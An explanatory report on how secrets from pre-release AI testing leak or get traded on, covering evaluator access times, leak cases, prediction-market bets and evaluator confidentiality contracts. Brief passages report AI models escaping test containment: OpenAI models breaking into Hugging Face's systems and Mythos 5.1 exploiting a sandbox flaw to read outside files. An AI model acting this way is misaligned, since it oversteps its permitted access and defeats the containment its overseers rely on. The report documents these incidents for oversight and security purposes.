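# Keeping pre-release AI evaluation results from leaking or being exploited

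## What secrets does testing an unreleased AI model create?

A pre-release evaluation tests an AI model's abilities, safeguards or behaviour before the public can use the model. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run many of these tests on their major models. They want to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a network, whether its safeguards hold up under attack, and whether it behaves as its developers intended. The results help them decide whether to release the model and with what restrictions. The companies do most of this work themselves, but they also use outside evaluators, who are people or organisations that test a company's models or review its safety work without being its employees.

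People who test an unreleased AI model learn facts about it before the public does. A tester may know in August that the model outperforms everything on the market, or that it will be released on the first Tuesday in September. Someone could make money from facts like these, and could use some test results to do real damage. Banks have had a similar problem for decades, because bankers who work on a takeover know about it before other investors do. Much of the vocabulary comes from finance. *Material non-public information* is unpublished information that a reasonable investor would consider important. An *information barrier* is the combination of rules, physical and technical separation, and monitoring that keeps confidential information from people who could misuse it.

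### From first checkpoint to system card

Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, is a convenient case to follow, because both the company and an outside evaluator wrote down much of what happened. (The general public gets the same model under the name Claude Fable 5.1, with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity.)

The researchers who train a model are the first to know about it. During training, they save copies of it, called checkpoints or snapshots, and test them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report the company published at launch, also describes a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Some staff know of models that their company has no plans to release. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered two such models.

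Anthropic also uses contract crowd workers, hired through data-work platforms, to choose between competing answers, evaluate safety and attack its models. These workers probably don't see scores or launch plans, but they may well see output from an unreleased model.

A company's own staff start using a new model for ordinary work before its launch. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5.1 extensively in their daily research and engineering, and the company gave that experience more weight than any benchmark when it judged that the model could not replace its senior researchers. Many employees can therefore know roughly how good a model is before any outsider does. OpenAI wrote in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that a model must pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether it behaves as intended, before staff may use it.

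METR, a nonprofit that measures how far AI systems can work on their own, was the main outside evaluator of Mythos 5.1's research abilities. It had access to the model for 10 business days through an API, a connection that lets software send the model tasks and collect its answers, and could read the model's reasoning (METR, 2026). Anthropic also shared scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview an employee. METR used one other source that it could not disclose. It concluded that the model was likely to be more capable than any model that was public at the time. Very few people outside Anthropic could have said this with authority before 1 September.

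Governments also test unreleased models, through bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It has become a diplomatic matter which officials see a model, and in what order. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the British institute. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British testers until US officials had checked them. The British government had secured a reversal by 12 October, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026), though the responsible minister would not promise it would last.

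Subject experts see a smaller part of the testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, a panel of experts took a helpful-only model through biological scenarios they had designed, from start to finish, and scored how much it would help a novice. A biologist on such a panel may have the most dangerous transcript from the whole process without knowing anything about the launch.

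Early-access customers are the last group to get access, and they make the release date harder to define. OpenAI opened GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on the day it announced the model, and to ordinary subscribers over the following days. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity and chose not to make it generally available.

The process ends with the system card. METR drafted its summary for the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic had a chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final version.

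### How long outsiders get, and how much they see

The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the access times that companies and evaluators had made public. An AI model did much of the compiling and the blogger spot-checked it, and many companies never publish a duration, so the list is a sample of uncertain quality. Its main entries for 2025 and early 2026 are these:

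| Model and launch | Outside evaluator | Time with the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks of work; access began four weeks before launch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | a week or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
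| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | one week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most serious risks. Only METR's time with GPT-5 comes close to that. Testers have had longer in the past. Judging by the dates in OpenAI's system card, red-teamers (testers who try to make a model or its safeguards fail) had snapshots of GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its launch in May 2024.

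Three working days is very little time to test a model. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an older post from the AI Security Institute, allows one to two weeks for even the lightest tier of automated tests, including time for staff to check and write up the results. Full expert red-teaming can take several weeks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long to develop.

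More recent evidence is mixed. Some testers interviewed for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) said they now get days of access instead of weeks, often through a single usage-capped connection shared by several testing groups. A few weeks later, METR had 10 business days with Mythos 5.1, which suggests that not all testers are equally short of time. Companies grant access voluntarily, and the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios that evaluators therefore have to stay on good terms with them.

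Most outside evaluators cannot examine a model in much depth either. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have. The few with early or privileged access could mostly just send prompts and read answers, without seeing the model's inner workings. Some evaluators have had more generous access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that OpenAI gave at least one outside evaluator two to three weeks of continuous access, and gave at least one a version without filters or training against harmful requests.

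The largest recent exception is METR's study of whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which ran for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team reviewed performance data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data, employee surveys and interviews with about 15 employees. Anthropic also shared a private version of its August risk report, according to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR still did not have unrestricted access to internal systems. An embedded evaluator is an outsider with employee-like access to systems, staff and documents, usually on the company's premises, and could learn even more.

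Even a short test can create a long-lasting secret, though. METR (2026) dated its observations on the next model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to 23 September, including its judgement that the model was a substantial step above its predecessor on tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic launched the model and published the observations on 9 November. For 47 days, METR's staff held an expert opinion on an unreleased product. Cutting an evaluator's access from three weeks to one makes the test worse and barely shortens the period of secrecy.

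### Six kinds of secret

*Capability scores* are valuable to people with money at stake. An investor could trade shares in the developer, its suppliers or its rivals. A gambler could bet on which company will have the best model through a prediction market, an exchange where people buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. A competitor could bring its own launch forward. People can also learn that a model is strong without seeing a score. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours before its release, and anyone who watched could have seen that the model was strong. This knowledge loses nearly all of its value when the company publishes, but scores for a model that the company keeps for its own use can stay valuable much longer.

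Early knowledge of a *safety failure* is also worth money, mostly to someone betting against the company. Axios reported that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing in July 2026. Anyone who learned of this before the public did could have traded on it. Most failures are smaller. An outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and disclosed it in the system card. Disclosure ends a trader's advantage, but an attacker can keep exploiting a weakness until the company fixes it. The public may also have a stronger claim to know about safety failures than about the other secrets.

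*Hazardous technical detail* is information that someone could use to cause harm, such as a prompt that gets past a safeguard, a model's answer to a question about a pathogen, or code that exploits a software flaw. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warned that evaluators who can retrain a model and examine its safety filters would learn bypass strategies that could help adversaries. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that one zero-day, an unpublished software flaw, can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that the Russian and North Korean governments are among the bidders. A hard cybersecurity test built from such flaws would be worth stealing for its questions alone. A flaw loses most of its value once users install the repair, but instructions for making a weapon stay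 dangerous, so it may never be safe to publish them.

Information about *release timing* is valuable to gamblers and competitors only until the launch, or until a delay or cancellation is announced. Evaluators can sometimes publish results before then without revealing the timing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November and referred to one system only as "Model 3 Early". Four days later, when Mythos 5.2 launched, METR disclosed that Model 3 Early was a snapshot of that model.

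*Training methods* are mainly useful to other developers. In that same assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Charnock and colleagues pointed out that an evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry such knowledge from one to another. No one can predict how long a method will stay valuable, because that depends on when rivals work it out for themselves. Contract terms published by OpenAI reflect this by ending the duty of confidence over most information after two years but protecting a trade secret for as long as it remains one.

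*Credentials*, finally, give their holder access to the model itself, while the other secrets here are facts about it. A password or access key may open a version that the public will never get. In a passage about chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The company can make a key useless by revoking it, but it has no way to switch off a stolen copy of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

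### Four ways a secret gets out or gets used

People use the word "leak" for four different failures, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

Accidental exposure comes from carelessness, such as when an employee leaves a draft system card on a public server or a tester pastes results into the wrong chat. Keeping fewer copies, using safer default settings and having a second person check material before publication all help. Threats of punishment help less because these leaks are unintentional.

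In a deliberate leak, someone passes a result to a journalist, a rival or a friend. A need-to-know rule reduces the number of people who could do this by limiting access to those whose task requires the information, and access records narrow the search after a leak. Someone who leaks because a danger alarms them might have used a proper channel if there had been one they trusted, but someone who leaks for a job offer would not.

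Private use of results for profit is harder to detect, because an evaluator doesn't have to share anything. They can read scores they are authorized to see, then go home and place a bet based on them. Charnock and colleagues list sensible protections from other industries, including temporary accounts, encrypted file transfer, audit trails and supervised reading rooms, but none of these would detect the bet. Catching it requires monitoring trades as well as files, which is why banks' experience is relevant.

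Technical controls work best against unauthorised use of the model. A tester might lend a login to a friend or, in an extreme case that Charnock and colleagues also raise, use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack. Accounts that expire at the end of a test address this directly, as do logs of every query if somebody reads them.

One mistake can set off several of these at once. An evaluator might accidentally upload an access key to a public code site, and a stranger who finds it might deliberately use it to run the model. Revoking the key locks the stranger out, but it doesn't recover the transcripts they saved or undo a bet they placed based on what they saw.

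## How have secrets about unreleased models leaked or been traded on?

Between December 2025 and October 2026, journalists reported several cases in which an unreleased model, or information about one, reached people who should not have had it, or in which someone seemed to be betting on such information. Some of these cases are well established, but in others the only public evidence is a suspiciously good bet.

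### The Mythos draft

On 26 March 2026, Fortune told Anthropic that outsiders could read files the company had never published. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, put the number at nearly 3,000, relying on Alexandre Pauwels, a Cambridge cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the material at Fortune's request. Many of the files were discarded images and logos from old blog posts. Others included a draft blog post announcing a model called Claude Mythos, a document about a private retreat for European chief executives, and an image whose title mentioned an employee's parental leave.

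The documents leaked because Anthropic's staff apparently forgot to mark them private in the company's content management system, an outside product that stores the website's pages and images and puts them online. The system made every uploaded file public by default. The documents did not appear on the website, but anyone who knew how to query the storage behind it could retrieve them without logging in. Pauwels and another researcher, Roy Paz of LayerX Security, found them separately.

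Anthropic closed off the files that day. It blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and described the material as early drafts that did not involve its AI systems or customer data. It is unclear how long the files had been open, or who else found them. Nolan pointed out that Apple exposed the names of new iPhones through its website in 2018, hours before launch, and that AI coding tools now make files like these much easier to find.

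Fortune published a second article the same evening, Nolan's *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (2026), with details of the draft. Anthropic wrote that it had finished training Mythos, that the model was expensive to run, and that a small group of organisations would get it first so that they could strengthen their defences. The draft page already had a publication date. Anthropic also claimed "dramatically higher scores on tests of software coding, academic reasoning, and cybersecurity" than Claude Opus 4.6, its best model at the time, but Nolan quoted no figures.

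The most useful line for an investor was probably Anthropic's judgement that the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities." An investor could guess from that line, without seeing any benchmark scores, how shareholders in security companies would react.

### How much of the share fall did the leak cause?

Shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler, SentinelOne, Okta, Netskope and Tenable fell 5% to 11% after Fortune's report, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*. Investors feared that more capable models would reduce demand for traditional security products.

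However, the wider market also fell on Friday 27 March. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Reels as Iran War Shatters Its Portfolio Defenses* (2026) describes a "full-blown rout" as efforts to end the Iran war failed. The S&P 500 fell 1.7% and the Nasdaq composite 2.1%, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 3/27/2026* (2026). The Global X Cybersecurity ETF, a fund that holds shares across the security industry, closed down 4.5%, according to a Bloomberg figure cited in VPNCentral's *Cybersecurity stocks slide after report says Anthropic is testing* (2026).

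The fund fell 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points more than the market, a gap the war does not obviously explain. This may overstate the unexplained part, because it assumes that security shares normally move one for one with the index. If the fund usually moves 1.3 times as far as the Nasdaq (an illustrative figure), the unexplained part shrinks to about 1.8 points.

The differences in how far companies' shares fell are better evidence that the leak mattered. Sharecast News' *US cybersecurity stocks slide on leaked details of new Anthropic AI model* (2026) reported that Tenable was down 8.3% during the session, while CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler were each down about 5.5%. The war alone would not explain Tenable's larger fall. Tenable's business is managing software vulnerabilities, which is close to what Mythos was supposed to be good at, and the investment bank Berenberg named it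 among the few companies for which the news was a real negative.

Berenberg still called the wider sell-off harsh. It estimated that helping developers write safer code, which Claude's security tools already did, made up about 1.2% of the cybersecurity market. Todd Weller, an analyst at Stephens, told Bloomberg that investors were "misinterpreting the news", Maliarenko and Saifutdinova reported for the financial site Oninvest. The fund was down 6.1% at one point on Friday but recovered some of the loss before the close. Somebody who had read the draft early could still have profited from other investors' reaction, whether or not it was sensible.

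Anthropic's public announcements have had similar effects. CTech reported that the same fund lost 4.9% in February after the company launched a tool that scans code for security flaws. Security shares dropped again in April after the Mythos announcement. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* recorded one-day falls of 11.4% for Zscaler and 7.5% for CrowdStrike, although some analysts had separate doubts about Zscaler. The leak was probably the main reason security shares did worse than the market on 27 March, but it accounts for only about half of the sector's fall. Some of that loss would probably have come anyway 12 days after Fortune's report, when Anthropic announced the model.

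Neither Nolan nor the market reporters named anyone who had traded on the draft before Fortune published. But someone could have found the file on Thursday without any contact with Anthropic staff. A $100,000 bet against the fund at that day's close would have been ahead by about $4,500 on Friday evening, before costs.

### An online group gets into Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and restricted it to its launch partners and around 40 other organisations. A small group of unauthorised users gained access the same day. They belonged to a private channel on the chat service Discord where people collect information about unreleased AI models, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). When Bloomberg first reported the access on 21 April, the group had been using the model regularly for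 two weeks.

The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, so it almost certainly had access. The other details come mostly from one anonymous source. One member reportedly had a working login through a job at one of Anthropic's contractors. The group combined it with information from an earlier data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to train AI, and correctly guessed where Anthropic had put the model. Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* also mentions shared accounts. If people did share accounts, usage logs might not have shown who made a given request.

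SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that the contractor "evaluates Anthropic models". That would make this the closest known case to a leak through an outside evaluator, but "evaluates" could describe a specialist laboratory that writes dangerous-capability tests or a company that supplies crowd workers. Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* notes that journalists could not establish which vendor was involved. It is also unclear whether the employee knowingly lent the login to the others or used it alongside them.

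The group seems to have gained only the use of the model. Its members described themselves as curious, and they reportedly avoided hacking tasks so they wouldn't be detected. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could access other unreleased Anthropic models. If so, its members could have tested and judged those models themselves before the public could, without seeing any of Anthropic's results.

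*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, who thought something like this "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. Lindner also said China must already have got in, but offered no direct evidence. His point about numbers is reasonable but doesn't quite fit this case, because the group reportedly got in through a vendor, and a shorter list of launch partners would not have kept it out.

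Anthropic said it was investigating "a report" of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. This wording suggests that it may have learned of the problem from journalists, as it had in March. Quiroz-Gutierrez, again citing Bloomberg, wrote on 23 April that the group still had access. On 27 May, Harris (2026), in *Anthropic investigation opened after Mythos accessed by Discord group*, distinguished what was known from what was "still being verified". Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its inquiry.

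The company noticed a later intrusion more quickly. In October 2026 it confirmed that researchers from the group Cathedral had used an AI agent to find a way into its internal systems in less than 12 hours. They reached some sales, personnel and IT data, including meeting notes and messages from Slack, the workplace chat service, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic said it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and had shut off the access the same day, and that the researchers had not reached source code or model weights. AiSeek does not mention evaluation results. But staff discuss their work in meetings and on Slack, so a company that keeps its test results in a secure database may still have the conclusions in its chat history.

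### Bets on OpenAI's plans

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. In the week before, a handful of accounts on the prediction market Polymarket had bet that the company would release a new language model by 13 December. The Information reported that four of the accounts made over $13,000 in total.

These bets are simple to place. A winning contract typically pays $1, so a price of 25 cents means that traders collectively think the event has about a 25% chance. At that price, somebody who knows that the launch is on Thursday can buy 4,000 contracts for $1,000 and collect $4,000, without understanding the model or having seen any test results.

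OpenAI later dismissed an employee for something similar. Fidji Simo, its chief executive of applications, told staff in an internal message in early 2026 that the person had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets (e.g. Polymarket)". Wired made the message public in February, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reproduces much of Wired's report. OpenAI's policies already banned staff from using confidential information for personal gain, and a spokesperson said this included prediction markets.

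OpenAI has not named the employee or described the bets. The employee's information might have been a launch date, a test result or a change of management. Nothing public links the employee to the GPT-5.2 accounts. Wired called the firing the first confirmed case of a large technology company dismissing someone over prediction-market trades, and employees of Google and KPMG have since faced similar allegations (Parisi, 2026, *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets*).

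The platforms were slow to object to such trading. Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that it was "cool" that the site "creates this financial incentive to divulge information to the market." But by the week of the OpenAI story, Kalshi, a rival exchange, had just banned two people it accused of insider trading, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*.

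Coplan's argument also implies a risk to the company whose secret is being traded on. Large purchases raise a contract's price, which anyone can see. An employee who bets heavily on a Thursday launch may therefore tip off a competitor, even without telling anyone about the launch.

### What a public ledger can and cannot prove

Outsiders can investigate Polymarket bets because the site runs on Polygon, a blockchain, which is a public ledger of transactions. The ledger identifies each trader's wallet by a string of characters instead of a name. Anyone can look up when a wallet first became active, what it was used to buy and at what price, and whether it was ever used to trade again. Share trades leave no such public trail because brokers keep their customers' records private.

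Unusual Whales, a financial data company, used the ledger to examine bets on OpenAI-related events since March 2023. It flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades, based on factors such as the account's age, its trading history and the significance of the investment. The bets were on the release dates of products such as the video generator Sora, GPT-5 and OpenAI's web browser, and on Sam Altman's job. In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman as chief executive, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return. The bet made over $16,000, and the wallet was never used to bet again.

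The most striking cluster of bets came in the 40 hours before the browser launch, when 13 wallets with no trading history put a combined $309,486 on the right outcome, about $24,000 each on average. Matt Saincome, the chief executive of Unusual Whales, told Wired that "the tell is the clustering."

The 13 wallets all bet on the same launch, so they won or lost together. At a price of 20 cents, a group like this would win one time in five by luck alone. If the bets had been unrelated, each with a 20% chance of success, the odds of all 13 winning would have been worse than one in a billion. The wallets might also have had a single owner. The sudden arrival of so much money from new accounts still needs explaining, and either a leak inside OpenAI or a good rumour on social media would explain it.

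Choosing suspicious bets after the event creates another problem, because it leaves out the losers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 new wallets place large, late bets on AI launches, that 50 belong to insiders who always win, and that the other 950 win 30% of the time. Only 50 of the 335 winners, or about 15%, would be insiders. A fairer test would count every new wallet that placed a large, late bet, including the losers, and compare their win rate with the odds implied by the prices they paid. If wallets that paid 30 cents a contract won 80% of the time over many launches, luck would be a poor explanation.

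A later study of military bets has the same difficulty. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a nonprofit, looked for accounts that opened, won a long-shot bet and then often cashed out and disappeared, according to Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026). It found 556 such wallets, of which 152 did particularly well in military and defence markets, making $8 million with a win rate of 97.2%. Some of that high win rate comes from the method, because the researchers were looking for accounts that had won a bet. David Szakonyi, the group's co-founder, also warned that large traders and bots often copy unusual bets, which can give them an insider's timing without inside knowledge.

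People can also time bets well using public information. The leaked Mythos page included a publication date, which anyone who found the page could have used to bet on the launch.

The browser wallets gave OpenAI good reason to check who had known the date. The evidence from the GPT-5.2 accounts is weaker, since lucky or attentive outsiders could easily have had four modest wins in one week. To link a wallet to a person, an investigator needs records that are not on the ledger, such as an exchange's customer files or an employer's list of who knew the secret. The dismissal is the only one of these cases in which an investigation is known to have connected a particular insider to the bets.

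### Have evaluation scores themselves leaked?

None of these cases is known to have exposed evaluation scores. The Mythos draft came closest, because in it Anthropic compared the new model's results with those of Opus 4.6, but the published reports contain no numbers. The suspicious bets on OpenAI concerned launch dates and Altman's job. In the vendor case, outsiders gained access to a model, but nobody has reported that they obtained test results. OpenAI has not disclosed what information the dismissed employee used, so it could have been a score.

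This is only weak evidence that people with access to scores have behaved well. A bet on a launch date is unusually easy to spot, because the launch is public, the deadline is fixed and the trades are recorded on an open ledger. If an evaluator saw strong results and quietly bought shares in a chip supplier, a company like Unusual Whales would find nothing.

| Kind of failure | Case | What outsiders obtained or insiders used | Who is known to have gained | Response |
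|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental exposure | Mythos draft, March 2026 | Model's name, launch plan, general claims about scores and cyber risk | No one | Anthropic closed off the files the same day |
| Unauthorised use of a model | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Access to a restricted model | The online group, which had at least two weeks' use | Anthropic opened an inquiry; outcome not public |
| Unauthorised access to company systems | Cathedral's researchers at Anthropic, October 2026 | Some internal business data, meeting notes and Slack messages | No one | Anthropic shut off the access the same day |
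| Private use for profit | OpenAI employee, reported February 2026 | Confidential information of an undisclosed kind | The employee, by an unknown amount if at all | OpenAI dismissed the employee |
| Suspected private use for profit | GPT-5.2 bets, December 2025 | Possibly the launch date | Four accounts, over $13,000 in total | Unknown |
| Suspected private use for profit | OpenAI browser bets, 2025 | Possibly the launch date | 13 new wallets, by an unreported amount | Unknown |

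## What do AI companies and outside evaluators agree to keep confidential?

OpenAI's staff policies already banned using its secrets on prediction markets, so it could dismiss the employee who did this. It relies on contracts with outside evaluators because it can't dismiss them in the same way. These contracts are hard to study, partly because OpenAI makes their terms confidential.

### OpenAI's terms, clause by clause

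In November 2025, OpenAI published extracts from its agreements with pre-release testers, which it called "illustrative". The extracts seem to come from at least two templates, since one passage refers to a "Supplier" who performs "Services", while the passage with the time limit refers to a "Receiving Party" and a "Researcher". An evaluator who signed one version may lack rights that appear in the other.

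The definition of confidential information covers anything about OpenAI's business, finances, products, technology or research that the evaluator learns while doing the work, as well as the evaluator's own work product. If a biosecurity group runs its own test on an unreleased model and gets a score of 62%, that score is OpenAI's confidential information. The definition excludes information that becomes public through no fault of the evaluator, that the evaluator already had, or that the evaluator got from someone who was free to share it. By publishing the extracts, OpenAI presumably freed its testers to discuss those clauses, but not the ones it left out.

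Evaluators also promise not to use confidential information "in any way, commercially or otherwise", except to do the work for OpenAI. Read strictly, this would stop a tester from using what it learned to advise a government or choose its next research project, even if it disclosed nothing, though OpenAI seems very unlikely to sue over the research project.

Evaluators may publish research based on their work if OpenAI approves it in writing, the use is non-commercial, and the publication reveals nothing confidential without prior written permission. OpenAI checks drafts for confidentiality and accuracy, and METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular have published after this review. The extracts contain no deadline for OpenAI's answer and no list of acceptable reasons for refusing.

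A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the evaluator's proposed publication date, so results can stop being confidential on launch day. But the definition applies to each version and snapshot separately. Testers often work on an early checkpoint or a helpful-only version, which the public may never get, and results from those versions stay confidential long after the launch.

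The two-year limit runs from the date each piece of information is disclosed. An evaluator who learned a score on 3 August 2026 could reveal it on 3 August 2028, unless it was a trade secret. The extracts do not make clear who decides what counts as a trade secret. A cautious evaluator would probably treat anything about training methods as permanently confidential.

Evaluators may also disclose what a law or court order requires. They must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. An informal request from an official probably wouldn't qualify, because it is not legally binding.

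The extracts contain no clause about returning or deleting material after a test. OpenAI's post discusses only what OpenAI itself retains. OpenAI offered "zero-data retention where needed", which normally means that the company does not store the tester's prompts and the model's answers. This protects the evaluator's test questions from OpenAI, but it does not cover transcripts on the evaluator's own laptops.

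### What happens to a worrying score

In a hypothetical case, OpenAI plans to launch a model on the 20th of the month. On the 12th, an evaluator finds that the helpful-only version can guide a novice through most of a dangerous laboratory procedure, and that the safeguards on the launch version fail one time in ten. The evaluator wants to publish on the 15th.

The evaluator can tell OpenAI about both results immediately, because that is the service it agreed to perform. It can't tell anyone else, even to warn another nonprofit or a journalist privately. Both results are work product and came from unreleased models, and publication needs written approval. If OpenAI has not replied by the 20th, the evaluator still has no right to publish.

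Once the model launches, the evaluator can also open an ordinary account, repeat the safeguard test on the public version and publish the new result. The researcher terms don't require approval for results from a generally available version. The public would then learn about the safeguards a few days after launch, when people with bad intentions already had access to the model. The helpful-only result would stay secret until OpenAI approved its release or two years passed.

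OpenAI would decide whether the paper could be published during the only week when publication could affect the launch. It might approve the paper within a day, and a company's right to refuse publication is not evidence that it has suppressed anything.

### Would the contract stop a bet?

The extracts don't mention securities trading or prediction markets, but the limit on use covers both, because neither trading securities nor betting on a launch date is a service to OpenAI. OpenAI could show a breach without proving that the evaluator disclosed anything.

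It would have to find out about the bet, though. The extracts don't require testers to declare their brokerage accounts or crypto wallets, or to ask before they trade. The contract may also be with an organisation, while the person who places the bet is one of its employees. OpenAI requires evaluators to adopt procedures that minimise unauthorised use and disclosure, but the extracts let evaluators choose those procedures.

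In a February post on confidentiality, the evaluator METR (2026) said it sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed. Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, including which company made it, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda". New staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. They may comment on AI developers using only public information.

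METR's staff guidance also warns against "forecasting on public prediction markets about topics we may have inside knowledge of." It lists this among easy mistakes, alongside calendar entries that show up on meeting-room displays and telling people that METR does *not* have access to a model (which lets them work out what it does have). METR seems to worry mainly that a forecast will reveal confidential information. That worry is reasonable, but the warning won't stop an employee who wants the money and uses an anonymous wallet. The published parts of the policy don't mention shares.

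### METR inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluation began on a small scale. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, but they could not query the model involved.

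Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a METR team. The Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR employees received company hardware, a place to work and access to internal tools, roughly on a par with Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk.

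METR's team can see nearly everything outside a short list of exclusions, whereas an ordinary tester gets only the few things a company chooses to share. The exclusions include customer data, legally privileged material and the internal design (architecture) of Anthropic's models. Anthropic excluded architecture because METR also works with other developers and because the design seldom matters for judging risk. When it does matter, Anthropic staff can share it with explicit internal approval.

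People with this sort of access will also learn things nobody meant to tell them. They may overhear, for example, that a training run failed or a launch was delayed by two weeks. Anthropic therefore limited the arrangement to a small team under an enforceable contract. The team can't share its work with METR's other employees, including researchers who are working with Anthropic on something else.

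Anthropic divides its evaluators into three tiers, with different rights to publish:

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What Anthropic selects for a narrow question | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More than in tier 1 | Anything, without approval, except for redactions in agreed categories |
| 3 (METR) | Roughly what an employee sees | The same as in tier 2 |

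METR is the only evaluator in the top tier. Anthropic can't veto its analysis, but it can require METR to remove material in the agreed categories, such as a passage that reproduces confidential intellectual property. Anthropic decides whether something falls into one of those categories, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also reported. METR may say publicly whether a cut was justified and how much access it had.

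That final decision could matter a lot if METR finds that a safeguard fails for a reason involving a confidential training method. Anthropic could remove the explanation and leave the conclusion. METR could object in public, but readers would know only that two well-informed parties disagreed and couldn't judge which was right.

The new terms have hardly been tested. METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's August risk report under an older agreement that let Anthropic block publication or redact anything. Anthropic redacted nothing, according to 春夏冬, and the discussions before the review was published on 20 October changed only some wording and improved the method of an experiment. The review was fairly critical. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards.

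This time Anthropic used its right to redact, cutting heavily from METR's November assessment of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and to explain whether its findings depended on it, so it printed a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Anthropic had similarly broad powers in both cases. It probably redacted more this time because an account of how a company speeds up its research is much more useful to a competitor than criticism of its risk report.

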